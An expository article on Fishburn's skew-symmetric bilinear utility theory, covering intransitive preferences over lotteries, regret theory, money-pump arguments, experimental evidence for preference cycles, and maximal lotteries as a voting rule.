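# Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility and cyclic preferences over lotteries

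## What Fishburn's theory keeps and drops from expected utility

Skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, a theory of choice under risk that Peter Fishburn published in 1982, generalizes expected utility. Expected utility assigns a number to each risky option, and an agent prefers the option with the higher number. SSB utility instead assigns a number to each pair of options. An agent can therefore prefer p to q, q to r and r to p, which is impossible when each option has its own number. The agent can still have a best choice if mixtures of the three are also available.

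The options in both theories are lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, for example $4,000 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Mixing two lotteries p and r gives another lottery, λp + (1−λ)r, which runs p with probability λ and r with probability 1−λ. The notation p ≻ q means that the agent prefers p to q, and p ~ q means that the agent is indifferent between them.

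John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put expected utility on an axiomatic footing in 1944. In the form that Fishburn (1988), in *Expected Utility*, gives them, their axioms are:

- *Order.* An agent who prefers p to q does not also prefer q to p, and both preference and indifference are transitive: whoever prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r, and likewise for indifference.
- *Independence.* If p ≻ q, then λp + (1−λ)r ≻ λq + (1−λ)r, for every lottery r and every λ strictly between 0 and 1.
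- *Continuity.* If p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.

Their theorem is that an agent satisfies all three exactly when there is a function u, linear in the probabilities, such that p ≻ q if and only if u(p) > u(q). When a lottery has finitely many outcomes, u(p) is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, Σ p(x)u(x). The agent's preferences determine u except for its zero and unit. Utilities represent only the agent's choices. If u($300) is halfway between u($0) and u($800), the agent is indifferent between $300 for sure and an even chance of $0 or $800, but this implies nothing about how intensely the agent enjoys money.

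### Two findings that strained the axioms

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that utility theory cannot reflect many people's actual preferences because it requires preferences to be transitive. His evidence included an experiment in which 62 college students compared three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z, in pairs. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students chose x over y, y over z and z over x.

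That count alone is weak evidence. If 62 students settled each comparison by tossing a coin, about a quarter of them, 15 or 16, would produce a cycle. But about half of those cycles would run in each direction, and all seventeen of May's ran in the same one. May's own explanation is that the students picked whichever partner was superior on two of the three criteria, which would produce cycles in that direction. So the students do seem to have been following a fairly sensible rule.

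Independence ran into trouble with money. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) gave 95 people these two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $3,000 for sure | $4,000 with probability 0.8 |
| Second choice | $3,000 with probability 0.25 | $4,000 with probability 0.20 |

A majority took the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the chance of $4,000 in the second. The second choice is the first with each option mixed with a three-quarters chance of nothing, so independence requires the same answer in both. No utility function fits both answers. If u($0) = 0, the first answer implies u($3,000) > 0.8 u($4,000), and the second implies the reverse once its inequality is multiplied by four.

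### Fishburn's three axioms

Fishburn gave up both independence and order, whereas many theories after 1979 gave up only independence. He credits the idea of scoring pairs to Germain Kreweras, who proposed it in a 1961 French conference paper on rationalizing intransitivities; Fishburn found axioms for it independently. After a shorter note in *Economics Letters* in 1981, he published his main paper, *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982), in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*. (The reference list of his 1988 survey misprints the first word of the title as "Normative".) His book *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988) treats the theory at length, and his 1991 article *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* surveys the wider field of intransitive models. By then he had lost patience with the order axiom. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) quote his remark that he long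 ago "ceased to understand why it should be a cornerstone of normative decision theory". Their paper, *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, uses SSB utility to study how to assign objects fairly by lot.

What he put in place of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is a different set of three.

Under Fishburn's continuity axiom, if p ≻ q ≻ r, then q ~ αp + (1−α)r for some α strictly between 0 and 1. This is close to the continuity axiom of expected utility and rules out much the same thing, an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for something better.

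*Convexity* requires that if p ≻ q, and the agent likes p at least as well as r, then p ≻ λq + (1−λ)r. The same holds with the preferences reversed, and if p ~ q and p ~ r, then p ~ λq + (1−λ)r. An agent who prefers p to both q and r must therefore prefer p to a coin toss between them. Someone who enjoys the coin toss for its own sake may violate this. Convexity is the part of independence that the theory keeps. Independence applies when the same r is mixed into both sides of a comparison, whereas convexity mixes only one side and holds the other fixed.

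*Symmetry.* Suppose p ≻ q ≻ r and p ≻ r, and suppose q is a midpoint in preference, so that q ~ ½p + ½r. Then

λp + (1−λ)r ~ ½p + ½q exactly when λr + (1−λ)p ~ ½r + ½q.

Under the symmetry axiom, if q sits midway between p and r, an indifference that holds among mixtures of the three still holds after p and r trade places. Under expected utility, the λ that makes the left-hand indifference true must be 0.75. Under SSB utility it may be another value, such as 0.8, but the same λ must also make the right-hand indifference true.

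Fishburn defended this axiom informally by saying that the degree to which an agent prefers p to q should equal, with the sign changed, the degree to which the agent prefers q to p. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) quotes a 1984 passage in which he calls himself "a bit uncertain" whether to regard this "more as a convention than a testable hypothesis". The informal version sounds like a convention, since it is hard to say what observation would refute it. But the axiom itself looks testable, at least in principle, because an experimenter could run the two searches for λ and compare the answers.

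Dropping symmetry would weaken the representation considerably. Continuity and convexity still yield a function φ of two lotteries with the right signs, as long as there is no most-preferred or least-preferred lottery, but φ need be linear only in its first argument, and φ(p,q) and φ(q,p) need not have the same size. Brandl and Brandt, who use a somewhat weaker form of convexity, give an example of the odd preferences this allows. Suppose there are only two outcomes, a and b, and an agent prefers p to q when p gives a with probability above two thirds and q gives it with probability below one third, and is indifferent in every other case. The agent is then indifferent between a 90% and a 50% chance of a, and between a 50% and a 10% chance, but prefers a 90% chance to a 10% chance.

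### The theorem, and the $3,000 again

Fishburn's theorem is that preferences satisfy continuity, convexity and symmetry if and only if there is a function φ on pairs of lotteries such that

p ≻ q exactly when φ(p,q) > 0,

where φ is skew-symmetric, meaning φ(q,p) = −φ(p,q), and bilinear, meaning linear in each of the two lotteries separately. It is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. (With u one could also add a constant. Adding a constant to φ would spoil the skew-symmetry.)

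Bilinearity makes φ manageable. An outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome for certain, so φ(x,y) has a meaning for outcomes x and y, and for lotteries with finitely many outcomes

φ(p,q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x,y),

with the sum running over all pairs of outcomes. To compare p with q, in other words, draw an outcome from each, independently, look up the score of that pair, and average. A table of scores for pairs of outcomes settles every comparison between lotteries.

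Take Kahneman and Tversky's choices, with made-up scores φ(4000,3000) = 1, φ(3000,0) = 5 and φ(4000,0) = 7. When the agent compares the sure $3,000 with the gamble, the gamble pays $4,000 four times in five (score −1 for the sure option) and nothing one time in five (score 5):

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5 = 0.2.

This is positive, so the agent takes the $3,000. In the second choice both options are risky and there are more pairs to count. Seen from the side of the $4,000 gamble, both options pay with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, only the gamble pays with probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and only the $3,000 option pays with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. (When neither pays, the score is zero.) So the total is

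0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 7 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.1,

and the agent takes the gamble. Both majority answers come out of one table.

The reversal depends on setting φ(4000,0) to 7. Expected utility would require φ(4000,0) to equal φ(4000,3000) + φ(3000,0), which is 6. With 6 in the last formula, the total is −0.05 and the agent still chooses the $3,000 option, as independence requires. Any value above 6⅓ produces the reversal, so an agent who reverses gives the gap between $4,000 and nothing more weight than the two smaller gaps combined. The example shows that the theory can accommodate the finding, but the theory doesn't predict it, since an agent with φ(4000,0) = 6 also satisfies SSB.

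### Weighted linear and expected utility as special cases

Expected utility is the case in which the scores always add up like that. Precisely, an SSB agent is an expected-utility agent if and only if

φ(p,q) + φ(q,r) + φ(r,p) = 0 for all p, q and r.

If we fix any r and define u(p) = φ(p,r), the condition rearranges to φ(p,q) = u(p) − u(q). The converse is immediate.

There is a halfway house. Put the order axiom back but leave independence out, and Fishburn showed that φ takes the form

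φ(p,q) = u(p)w(q) − u(q)w(p),

where u and w are both linear and w is never negative. Where w is positive this amounts to ranking lotteries by the ratio u(p)/w(p). Each lottery has a number of its own again, but now the number is one average divided by another. This is weighted linear utility. Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon had already axiomatized it in 1979, and it reduces to expected utility when w is constant. One need not assume the whole order axiom to get there. Nakamura (2000), in *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles*, reports Fishburn's finding that transitive indifference is enough, because given the other axioms it forces strict preference to be transitive as well. Nakamura also proves that under continuity and convexity an agent with no three-step cycles has no longer ones either.

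The $3,000 example fits weighted utility. Let u be 0, 5 and 7 for $0, $3,000 and $4,000, and let w be 1, 1 and 1.2. These values reproduce the table of scores exactly. The ratio of expected u to expected w is 5 for the sure $3,000 and about 4.83 for the gamble. When both chances are cut to a quarter, the ratios become 1.25 and about 1.35, so the preference reverses. The reversal is therefore consistent with transitive preferences, and the case for the full SSB theory has to rest on cycles, such as May's. His students' rule corresponds to letting φ(x,y) be the number of criteria on which x beats y minus the number on which y beats x, so that φ(x,y) = φ(y,z) = φ(z,x) = 1.

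A picture makes the relation between the theories easier to see. Take three outcomes x, y and z and draw the lotteries over them as points in a triangle, with each outcome for certain at a corner. For any lottery q, the lotteries indifferent to q form a straight line through q. (Straightness comes from convexity; several rival theories, including Mark Machina's, allow curves.) In SSB utility all these lines are parallel or pass through a single point m, and one can write down where m is. Its weights on x, y and z are proportional to

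φ(y,z), φ(z,x) and φ(x,y),

because with those weights φ(m,x), φ(m,y) and φ(m,z) all come out as zero.

If these three numbers sum to zero, they can't be rescaled to sum to one, so m is at infinity and the indifference lines are parallel, as in expected utility. If the agent strictly ranks the three outcomes without a cycle, the numbers have mixed signs, and when their sum is not zero, m lies outside the triangle and the lines fan out from it, as in weighted linear utility. In the $3,000 example, m has weights of −5 on $4,000, 7 on $3,000 and −1 on $0, so it is a point in the plane but not a lottery. If the agent's preferences over the outcomes form a cycle, all three numbers have the same sign, so m lies inside the triangle. It is then a lottery, and the agent is indifferent between it and every other lottery in the triangle.

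The two axioms that Fishburn dropped are not independent of each other within his theory. As Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, point out, SSB utility allows intransitivity only by way of violations of independence: add independence back and the theory collapses into expected utility. The cycle with scores of 1 shows why. There the agent prefers p to q, q to r and r to p. Keep a share λ of p and of q and fill up both with r. Then

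φ(λp + (1−λ)r, λq + (1−λ)r) = λ(3λ − 2),

which is negative as soon as r makes up more than a third of each mixture. The agent prefers p to q but reverses when the same r dilutes both. Anyone who finds independence compelling and transitivity dispensable therefore needs another theory, and Hara and colleagues build one. In place of a single φ they have a collection of sets of utility functions, and the agent likes p at least as well as q when every set contains at least one function that ranks p at least as high.

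### Regret theory and states of the world

At about the same time, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, arrived at nearly the same formula from psychology. In their regret theory (1982), people choose between acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world s. The theory assumes that someone who chooses act f over act g will compare what f brought with what g would have brought, and will rejoice or feel regret accordingly. The agent prefers f to g when the probability-weighted average of φ(f(s),g(s)) over the states is positive.

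If the two acts depend on unrelated events, outcome x from one meets outcome y from the other with probability p(x)q(y), and the average is Fishburn's double sum. So for independent lotteries, as Brandl and Brandt note, SSB utility and regret theory coincide. For acts that depend on the same events they can come apart, and Fishburn's 1988 survey has a good example with one roll of a die:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
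|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $600 | $700 | $800 | $900 | $1,000 | $500 |
| g | $500 | $600 | $700 | $800 | $900 | $1,000 |

Considered as lotteries, f and g are identical, since each pays every amount from $500 to $1,000, in steps of $100, with probability one sixth. Skew-symmetry makes φ(p,p) zero, so an SSB agent who looks only at the lotteries must be indifferent. Fishburn reports that some people prefer f, which is $100 better on five faces out of six, while others prefer g because they dread losing $500 on the sixth. Regret theory allows both preferences. An agent for whom one large gap counts for more than the small gaps that make it up, as with the 7 above, will prefer g.

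Fishburn also axiomatized the version with states. In *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1987), Fishburn and LaValle let each state yield a lottery and derived both φ and the agent's subjective probabilities from preferences. For acts that yield plain outcomes, *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) shows that the regret formula follows from Leonard Savage's axioms for subjective expected utility if the ordering axiom is weakened and a dominance condition is added. Regret is not part of these axioms, and Fishburn said his approach relates to Loomes and Sugden's roughly as von Neumann and Morgenstern's relates to older theories that took utility to measure intensity of feeling.

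Regret preferences that compare lotteries state by state seem to be transitive if and only if they are expected utility. *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* reports this result, and adds that transitive preferences outside expected utility remain possible when the lotteries are independent and regret is measured against the whole forgone lottery. The state-by-state result comes from a 2011 paper by Sushil Bikhchandani and Uzi Segal, and it now needs some care because Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, refute a proposition in that paper. The proposition held that an agent with transitive and continuous regret-based preferences must be indifferent between any two acts with the same distribution of outcomes.

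## Choosing from a cycle, and whether it is rational

If an agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, then whichever of the three the agent chooses, the agent prefers another. Fishburn's theory avoids this problem by letting the agent choose among mixtures of the three as well. There is then always a *maximal element*, meaning an available lottery to which the agent prefers no other available lottery.

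The proof treats φ as the payoff table of a game in which two players each pick a lottery, p and q, and the second player pays the first φ(p,q). Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives such a game a value v: the first player has a lottery that guarantees winning at least v, and the second has one that guarantees losing at most v. Because φ(q,p) = −φ(p,q), the two players are in identical positions, so the second player's best guarantee, −v, must equal the first player's, v. Hence v = 0, and there is a lottery m with φ(m,q) ≥ 0 for every available q, which means that m is maximal. The agent has no actual opponent. The game is only a way to find m, which in practice is computed by linear programming.

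With three options in a cycle, m is the point inside the triangle where all the indifference lines meet. If x beats y by α, y beats z by β and z beats x by γ, its weights on x, y and z are β, γ and α, each divided by α + β + γ. No other mixture of the three is maximal. To see why, write m₁, m₂ and m₃ for the weights of any maximal mixture. Then

φ(m,x) = γm₃ − αm₂,  φ(m,y) = αm₁ − βm₃,  φ(m,z) = βm₂ − γm₁.

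None of these three values may be negative, and their average, weighted by m, is φ(m,m) = 0. No weight can be zero, so all three values must be, which leaves only the weights just given. Each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so, oddly, if x starts to beat y by more, the extra weight goes to z.

### The Steinhaus-Trybula paradox

May's students had cyclic preferences because they compared people on three criteria, but cycles can also arise when the outcomes have a single transitive ranking. An agent with *pairwise-comparison preferences*, for example, prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome when both are drawn independently. In SSB terms, φ(x,y) is 1 if x is better than y, −1 if it is worse and 0 if they are equally good, so the agent ignores how much better one outcome is than another. This can be a reasonable way to choose.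 In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) imagine a fund manager who rewards a broker for picking the portfolio that does better over the year, however small the margin.

Let the outcomes be a, b, c and d, from best to worst. Brandl and Brandt use these three lotteries:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| r | 0 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

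Lottery p beats q when q yields d and loses when q yields a, so φ(p,q) = 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5. Lottery q beats r whenever q yields a, and loses when q yields d and r yields b, so φ(q,r) = 2/5 − (3/5)(3/5) = 1/25. Lottery r beats p when r yields b and loses when r yields d, so φ(r,p) = 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5. The agent therefore prefers p to q, q to r and r to p.

Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described this effect in 1959. It needs at least four outcomes. With three ranked outcomes, pairwise-comparison preferences are a case of weighted linear utility, so they are transitive.

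If only p, q, r and their mixtures are available, the rule gives weights proportional to 1/25, 1/5 and 1/5. The best mixture m is therefore 1/11 p + 5/11 q + 5/11 r. Multiplied out, it yields a with probability 2/11, b with 3/11, c with 1/11 and d with 5/11. Against p, which always yields c, it does better with probability 5/11 and worse with probability 5/11. (If a were available for certain, the agent would simply take that.)

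Calling m "best" is a slight overstatement. The agent is indifferent between m and each of p, q and r, so m doesn't beat any of them. But nothing in the triangle beats m, whereas r beats p, p beats q and q beats r.

### Consistent choices without transitivity

The existence of a maximal element doesn't depend on all the assumptions of SSB utility. As Brandl and Brandt report, Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that continuous and convex preferences have a maximal element in every non-empty, closed and bounded convex set of lotteries, even if they aren't transitive.

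One might still worry that an agent with cycles would choose erratically as the set of available lotteries changes. Brandl and Brandt consider two conditions that rule out erratic choice, both adapted from Amartya Sen's work on finite sets:

- *Contraction.* A lottery that the agent chooses from a set is also one that the agent chooses from any smaller set containing it.
- *Expansion.* A lottery that the agent chooses from each of two sets is also one that the agent chooses from their union with all mixtures added.

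They prove that a continuous rule for choosing from convex sets satisfies both conditions if and only if it picks the maximal elements of some continuous and convex preference relation. Unlike in Sen's finite setting, this relation may contain cycles.

The theorem shows that cycles are compatible with a sensible notion of consistency, but it gives someone who insists on a stronger notion no reason to accept them. The agent is indifferent among all mixtures of m and p, so p is an acceptable choice when only those mixtures are available. From the whole triangle, the agent accepts m but rejects p, because r is now available. Contraction and expansion permit this, but the weak axiom of revealed preference, a stronger condition common in economics, does not. It requires that if m and p are both acceptable in the smaller set and m is still acceptable in the larger one, then p is too. Brandl and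 Brandt acknowledge that conditions this strong bring transitivity back.

Neither result covers the bare set of p, q and r without mixtures, and that set is enough for an exploiter.

### The money pump

In the standard money pump, the agent starts with p, swaps it for r, swaps r for q and then pays a little to get p back. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility, but concedes that this one works only against agents who don't look ahead. An agent who knows the whole sequence of offers will foresee the payment, accept r and stop.

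Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence, which he and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised. The agent holds p and knows all the offers in advance. Let p⁻ be a slightly worse version of p, such as one that yields c with probability 0.95 and d with probability 0.05.

1. The exploiter offers to swap p for p⁻. If the agent accepts, there are no more offers.
2. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers to swap p for q. Again, accepting ends the matter.
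3. If the agent refuses again, the exploiter offers to swap p for r.

We can work backwards from the third offer, where the agent would take r. Refusing the second offer therefore means ending up with r, and the agent prefers q, so it would accept. Refusing the first offer then means ending up with q. Since φ(p⁻,q) = 0.95 × 1/5 − 0.05 × 2/5 = 0.17 is positive, the agent prefers p⁻ to q and accepts the first offer. It ends up with p⁻, which is worse than p, although it could have kept p by refusing all three offers. The exploiter could have made p⁻ a good deal worse in this example, since the agent prefers p⁻ to q as long as the chance of d is below one third.

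This argument assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, and that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still reachable from there. Gustafsson adds that the rarity of meeting such an exploiter is no defence, because whether preferences are rational shouldn't depend on luck.

Fishburn replied in 1991 that the money-pump argument brings "transitive thinking" about money into a world where preferences are intransitive. This reply has some force against the endless version of the argument, in which the exploiter repeats the cycle of trades until the payments ruin the agent, because it is fair to ask why an agent with intransitive preferences should add up a chain of losses in the usual way.

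It has much less force against the three offers above. The agent loses only once, and comparing p directly with p⁻ shows the loss without relying on a chain of preferences. The loss needn't be monetary, and here it is a 5% chance of d.

*Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) defends cycles differently, arguing that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases because what it calls differential utility functions need not be linear. This is similar to letting φ(4000,0) exceed the sum of the two smaller gaps. The argument helps explain how someone could reasonably hold each preference in a cycle, but the exploiter's offers are a problem for someone who holds all of them at once.

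### Mixtures, and what happens after the draw

Brandl and Brandt give a reply specific to convex sets. They point out that the money pump offers the agent only pairs of options, never p, q, r and all their mixtures together. An agent who could choose from the whole triangle would pick m and would have no reason to pay to exchange it, since nothing beats m.

That is correct before the lottery m is drawn, provided the agent declines to swap when indifferent. Otherwise an exploiter could move the agent from m to p for nothing, from p to r for a fee, and from r back to m for nothing. But after the draw, the agent holds p with probability 1/11, and an agent who holds p prefers r.

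An agent that can randomize during the three offers can produce m by refusing p⁻, accepting q with probability 5/11 and, if the third offer arrives, accepting r with probability 5/6. The agent prefers this plan as a whole to paying, since φ(m,p⁻) = 0.05 × 6/11, or about 0.027. But at the third offer it prefers r for certain to a 5/6 chance of r and a 1/6 chance of p. Foreseeing that it would take r, the agent would take q for certain at the second offer, and so takes p⁻ at the first. It pays even though mixtures are available throughout, because it has no way of sticking to the plan.

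Gustafsson describes another money pump that starts from a mixture. The agent holds a lottery with equal chances of p, q and r, which is the best mixture when the three margins are equal. After the draw, the exploiter will offer to swap the result for the option that beats it, for a fee. An agent who foresees accepting can expect equal chances of the three options again, minus the fee. The agent therefore does better to pay the exploiter a smaller fee at the start to go away.

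So Brandl and Brandt's reply needs an agent who can commit, or who chooses a whole plan and then carries it out. Fishburn's work on decision analysis takes the second approach. A decision problem can be written as a tree, with choices and chance events in order, or as a table that lists each complete plan and what it yields in each state of the world. In *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987), LaValle and Fishburn showed that linear programming finds the best choice for an SSB agent once the problem is in table form. If the agent's preferences are transitive, which in their state-by-state setting makes them expected-utility preferences, the usual method of working backwards through the tree also finds the best choice. With the three offers above, the agent gets m by choosing from the table but p⁻ by working backwards through the tree.

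It is disputed whether one may replace the tree with the table. *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?*, a note in *Management Science*, claims that most analyses of trees are proper without independence, but that converting a tree into a table is not permissible. If that is right, an SSB agent can't escape the exploiter by appealing to the table.

Gustafsson also argues against *resolute choice*, the policy of following a plan that one would not follow if one had not adopted it. Suppose the draw has landed on p and r is on offer. An agent who keeps p while still preferring r is acting against an all-things-considered preference. If the agent stops preferring r, they avoid exploitation only by giving up the cyclic preferences, which is what the money pump was meant to show they must do. If the agent has a device that makes swapping impossible, that device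 is an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and someone could charge for it.

In an apparent counterexample from Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and is indifferent about which of her two children gets it. She tosses a coin, it lands in Abigail's favour, and she then prefers to give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson answers that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from one given unfairly. An SSB agent could try to distinguish c after a draw from c without one in the same way, but φ would then need separate entries for the two, and the original cycle might disappear.

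This need not matter when someone else carries out the draw and the result is final, because the agent never gets to act on the preference for r, and m is a stable choice. Cyclic preferences do leave an agent worse off if the agent can reopen the decision and is unwilling to act against a present preference. Transitivity alone would not remove the problem. Agents with weighted linear utility have transitive preferences but violate independence, and Gustafsson has a separate money pump for agents who violate independence.

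### Do people have cyclic preferences?

May's students chose among imaginary partners, whereas Butler and Pogrebna used real money and designed their lotteries with the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox in mind. They gave 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick eleven sets of three lotteries, each lottery with three equally likely payments. The students made all three pairwise choices in each set, ranked the three lotteries, and later repeated both tasks. Each student then drew one question at random and received whatever the chosen lottery paid.

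One set produced far more cycles than the others:

| Lottery | Three equally likely payments |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

Students chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% of the time and X over Z 73% of the time. Of the 200 sets of answers, 119 were cycles. The rate of cycles was 26.5% across the ten sets of options other than a control, and 6% in the control.

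The 26.5% is weak evidence by itself, because coin tosses would produce nearly as many cycles, as with May's students. Repetition is better evidence. The same cycle appeared in both rounds 117 times in 1,000, compared with about 31 if students had tossed coins. The 51 students who changed their answers least between rounds averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, against 4.6 for the rest, so the least consistent students did not produce most of the cycles.

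The results are hard to explain by supposing that each student had transitive preferences that varied from moment to moment. Such preferences could produce cycles in at most 29.6% of answers to any set, about half the rate observed for X, Y and Z. Students would also have chosen Y over Z at least as often as they ranked Y first of the three, because every ranking with Y on top has Y above Z. But they ranked Y first 48.5% of the time and chose it over Z in only 35.5% of pairwise choices.

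Most of the cycles, however, ran in the opposite direction from the one pairwise-comparison preferences produce. An agent who wants the likelier winner prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, but the typical student had the reverse preferences. Across the ten sets, these reverse cycles accounted for about 19 of the 26 percentage points. Brandl and Brandt cite the experiment as significant evidence for pairwise-comparison preferences, which seems too generous. SSB utility in general can accommodate the students' cycle if φ gives large gaps extra weight.

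Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objected that standard tests on choice frequencies can't properly separate transitive from intransitive models when people have a mixture of preference patterns and make errors. He reanalysed the data using whole patterns of choices. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supports the original evidence.

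Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to address the problem of errors. People decide faster when their preference is stronger, and they make more mistakes when they are close to indifferent. So if cycles were mostly mistakes, they should usually include a slow choice.

The formal method infers that a person prefers x to y, or is indifferent, if for every time limit t they chose x within t at least as often as y. This inference holds whatever the shape of the noise, provided that the noise averages zero and that stronger momentary preferences produce faster choices. A cycle counts as genuine only if the method establishes every preference in it.

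They applied this method to two existing experiments with single-prize lotteries. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each; in the second, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. The method settled every preference in 21% of the potential cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. On average, 19% of each person's settled cycles in the first experiment and 14% in the second were genuinely intransitive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' 2024 version adds a cruder check. Of the cycles that appeared in choice frequencies, 54% in the first experiment and 90% in the second consisted entirely of choices that were fast for that person.

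This is good evidence that some people's preferences really are cyclic, though it depends heavily on the two assumptions about noise and speed. It is weaker evidence for Fishburn's theory, because the method allows any skew-symmetric score for pairs of lotteries and doesn't test whether the score is bilinear. In the most frequent cycles, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning it. Then, when offered the first lottery against the last, they chose the first, giving up a large part of their chance of winning to get the large prize back.

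## Maximal lotteries as a voting rule

A group can have cyclic preferences even when each member has a plain ranking of the options. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed this out in 1785, and three voters are enough to show it:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c |
| Voter 2 | b | c | a |
| Voter 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Whichever option the group adopts, two of the three voters would rather have another.

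The *majority margin* of a over b is the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. In this example a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a margin of 1. A margin changes sign when the two options trade places, so a table of margins is skew-symmetric. Fishburn's double sum extends the table to lotteries, giving an SSB utility φ for the group. φ(p,q) is the expected margin of an option drawn from p over an option drawn from q. The table of margins is also the sum of the voters' individual tables if each voter is given a pairwise-comparison preference, which scores each pair 1, −1 or 0.

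A *maximal lottery* is a maximal element for this φ, so the minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Linear programming can find one. With n options, the program looks for n probabilities that sum to one and satisfy φ(p,x) ≥ 0 for each option x. By linearity, φ(p,q) ≥ 0 then holds for every lottery q. In Condorcet's example, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. If the number of voters is odd and no ranking contains ties, there is only one maximal lottery.

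Kreweras, who had the idea of scoring pairs before Fishburn, also proposed this rule first, in 1965. He used only the signs of the margins, so a win by one vote counted as much as a landslide. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, arrived at the rule independently and studied it in more detail. He allowed the rule to use the margins themselves, their signs, or any other function of them that changes sign when they do. Most later work uses the margins themselves.

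### One hundred delegates and four budgets

Brandl and Brandt illustrate the rule with 100 delegates who must divide a nation's tax budget among four departments. The delegates have four proposals, and the last column shows the result.

| | A | B | C | D | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25.0% |
| Transportation | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 26.7% |
| Health | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30.0% |
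| Military | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 18.3% |

From best to worst, 25 delegates rank the proposals A, B, C, D; 20 rank them B, A, C, D; 45 rank them C, A, D, B; and 10 rank them D, B, C, A.

70 delegates prefer A to B and 30 prefer B to A, so A beats B by 40. B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. A and C each beat D by 80, but D beats B by 10, so every proposal loses to at least one other.

Leave D aside for a moment. The rule for three options in a cycle gives A, B and C weights proportional to 10, 10 and 40, so the best mixture is

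p = 1/6 A + 1/6 B + 2/3 C,

which ties with each of A, B and C. Against D it scores

φ(p,D) = 1/6 × 80 − 1/6 × 10 + 2/3 × 80 = 65,

so D can't upset it. D can't get a share of the result either, because any lottery that gives D a probability d loses to p by 65d.

The delegates can mix the budgets themselves instead of drawing lots, but the assumptions about their preferences are then harder to justify. A delegate who ranks the proposals A, B, C, D and has pairwise-comparison preferences is indifferent between C and an even mixture of A and D. This makes sense for a coin toss, which gives something better than C half the time and something worse the other half. As a budget, though, the even mixture is C with ten percentage points taken from health and split between education and the military. It is very unlikely that all 25 delegates with this ranking would consider that budget exactly as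 good as C. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their assumptions are restrictive for budgets and rule out diminishing returns from spending more on one department.

### Arrow's theorem without a social ordering

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures turn voters' rankings into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

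- *Unrestricted domain.* The procedure works for any rankings the voters may have.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Pareto.* If every voter prefers x to y, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's preference between x and y depends only on the voters' preferences between x and y. (This has nothing to do with the independence axiom of expected utility.)
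- *No dictator.* No voter's strict preferences prevail whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five. Majority voting fails only the ordering condition.

Arrow first defended that condition as part of rational choice. The economist James Buchanan objected that this transfers a property of individuals to groups. In 1963 Arrow gave another reason, that an ordering makes the group's choice independent of the path it takes to get there. Relaxing the condition so that only the group's strict preferences have to be transitive doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that the remaining procedures are all oligarchies, in which some set of voters decides the outcome whenever its members all agree, and each member has a veto.

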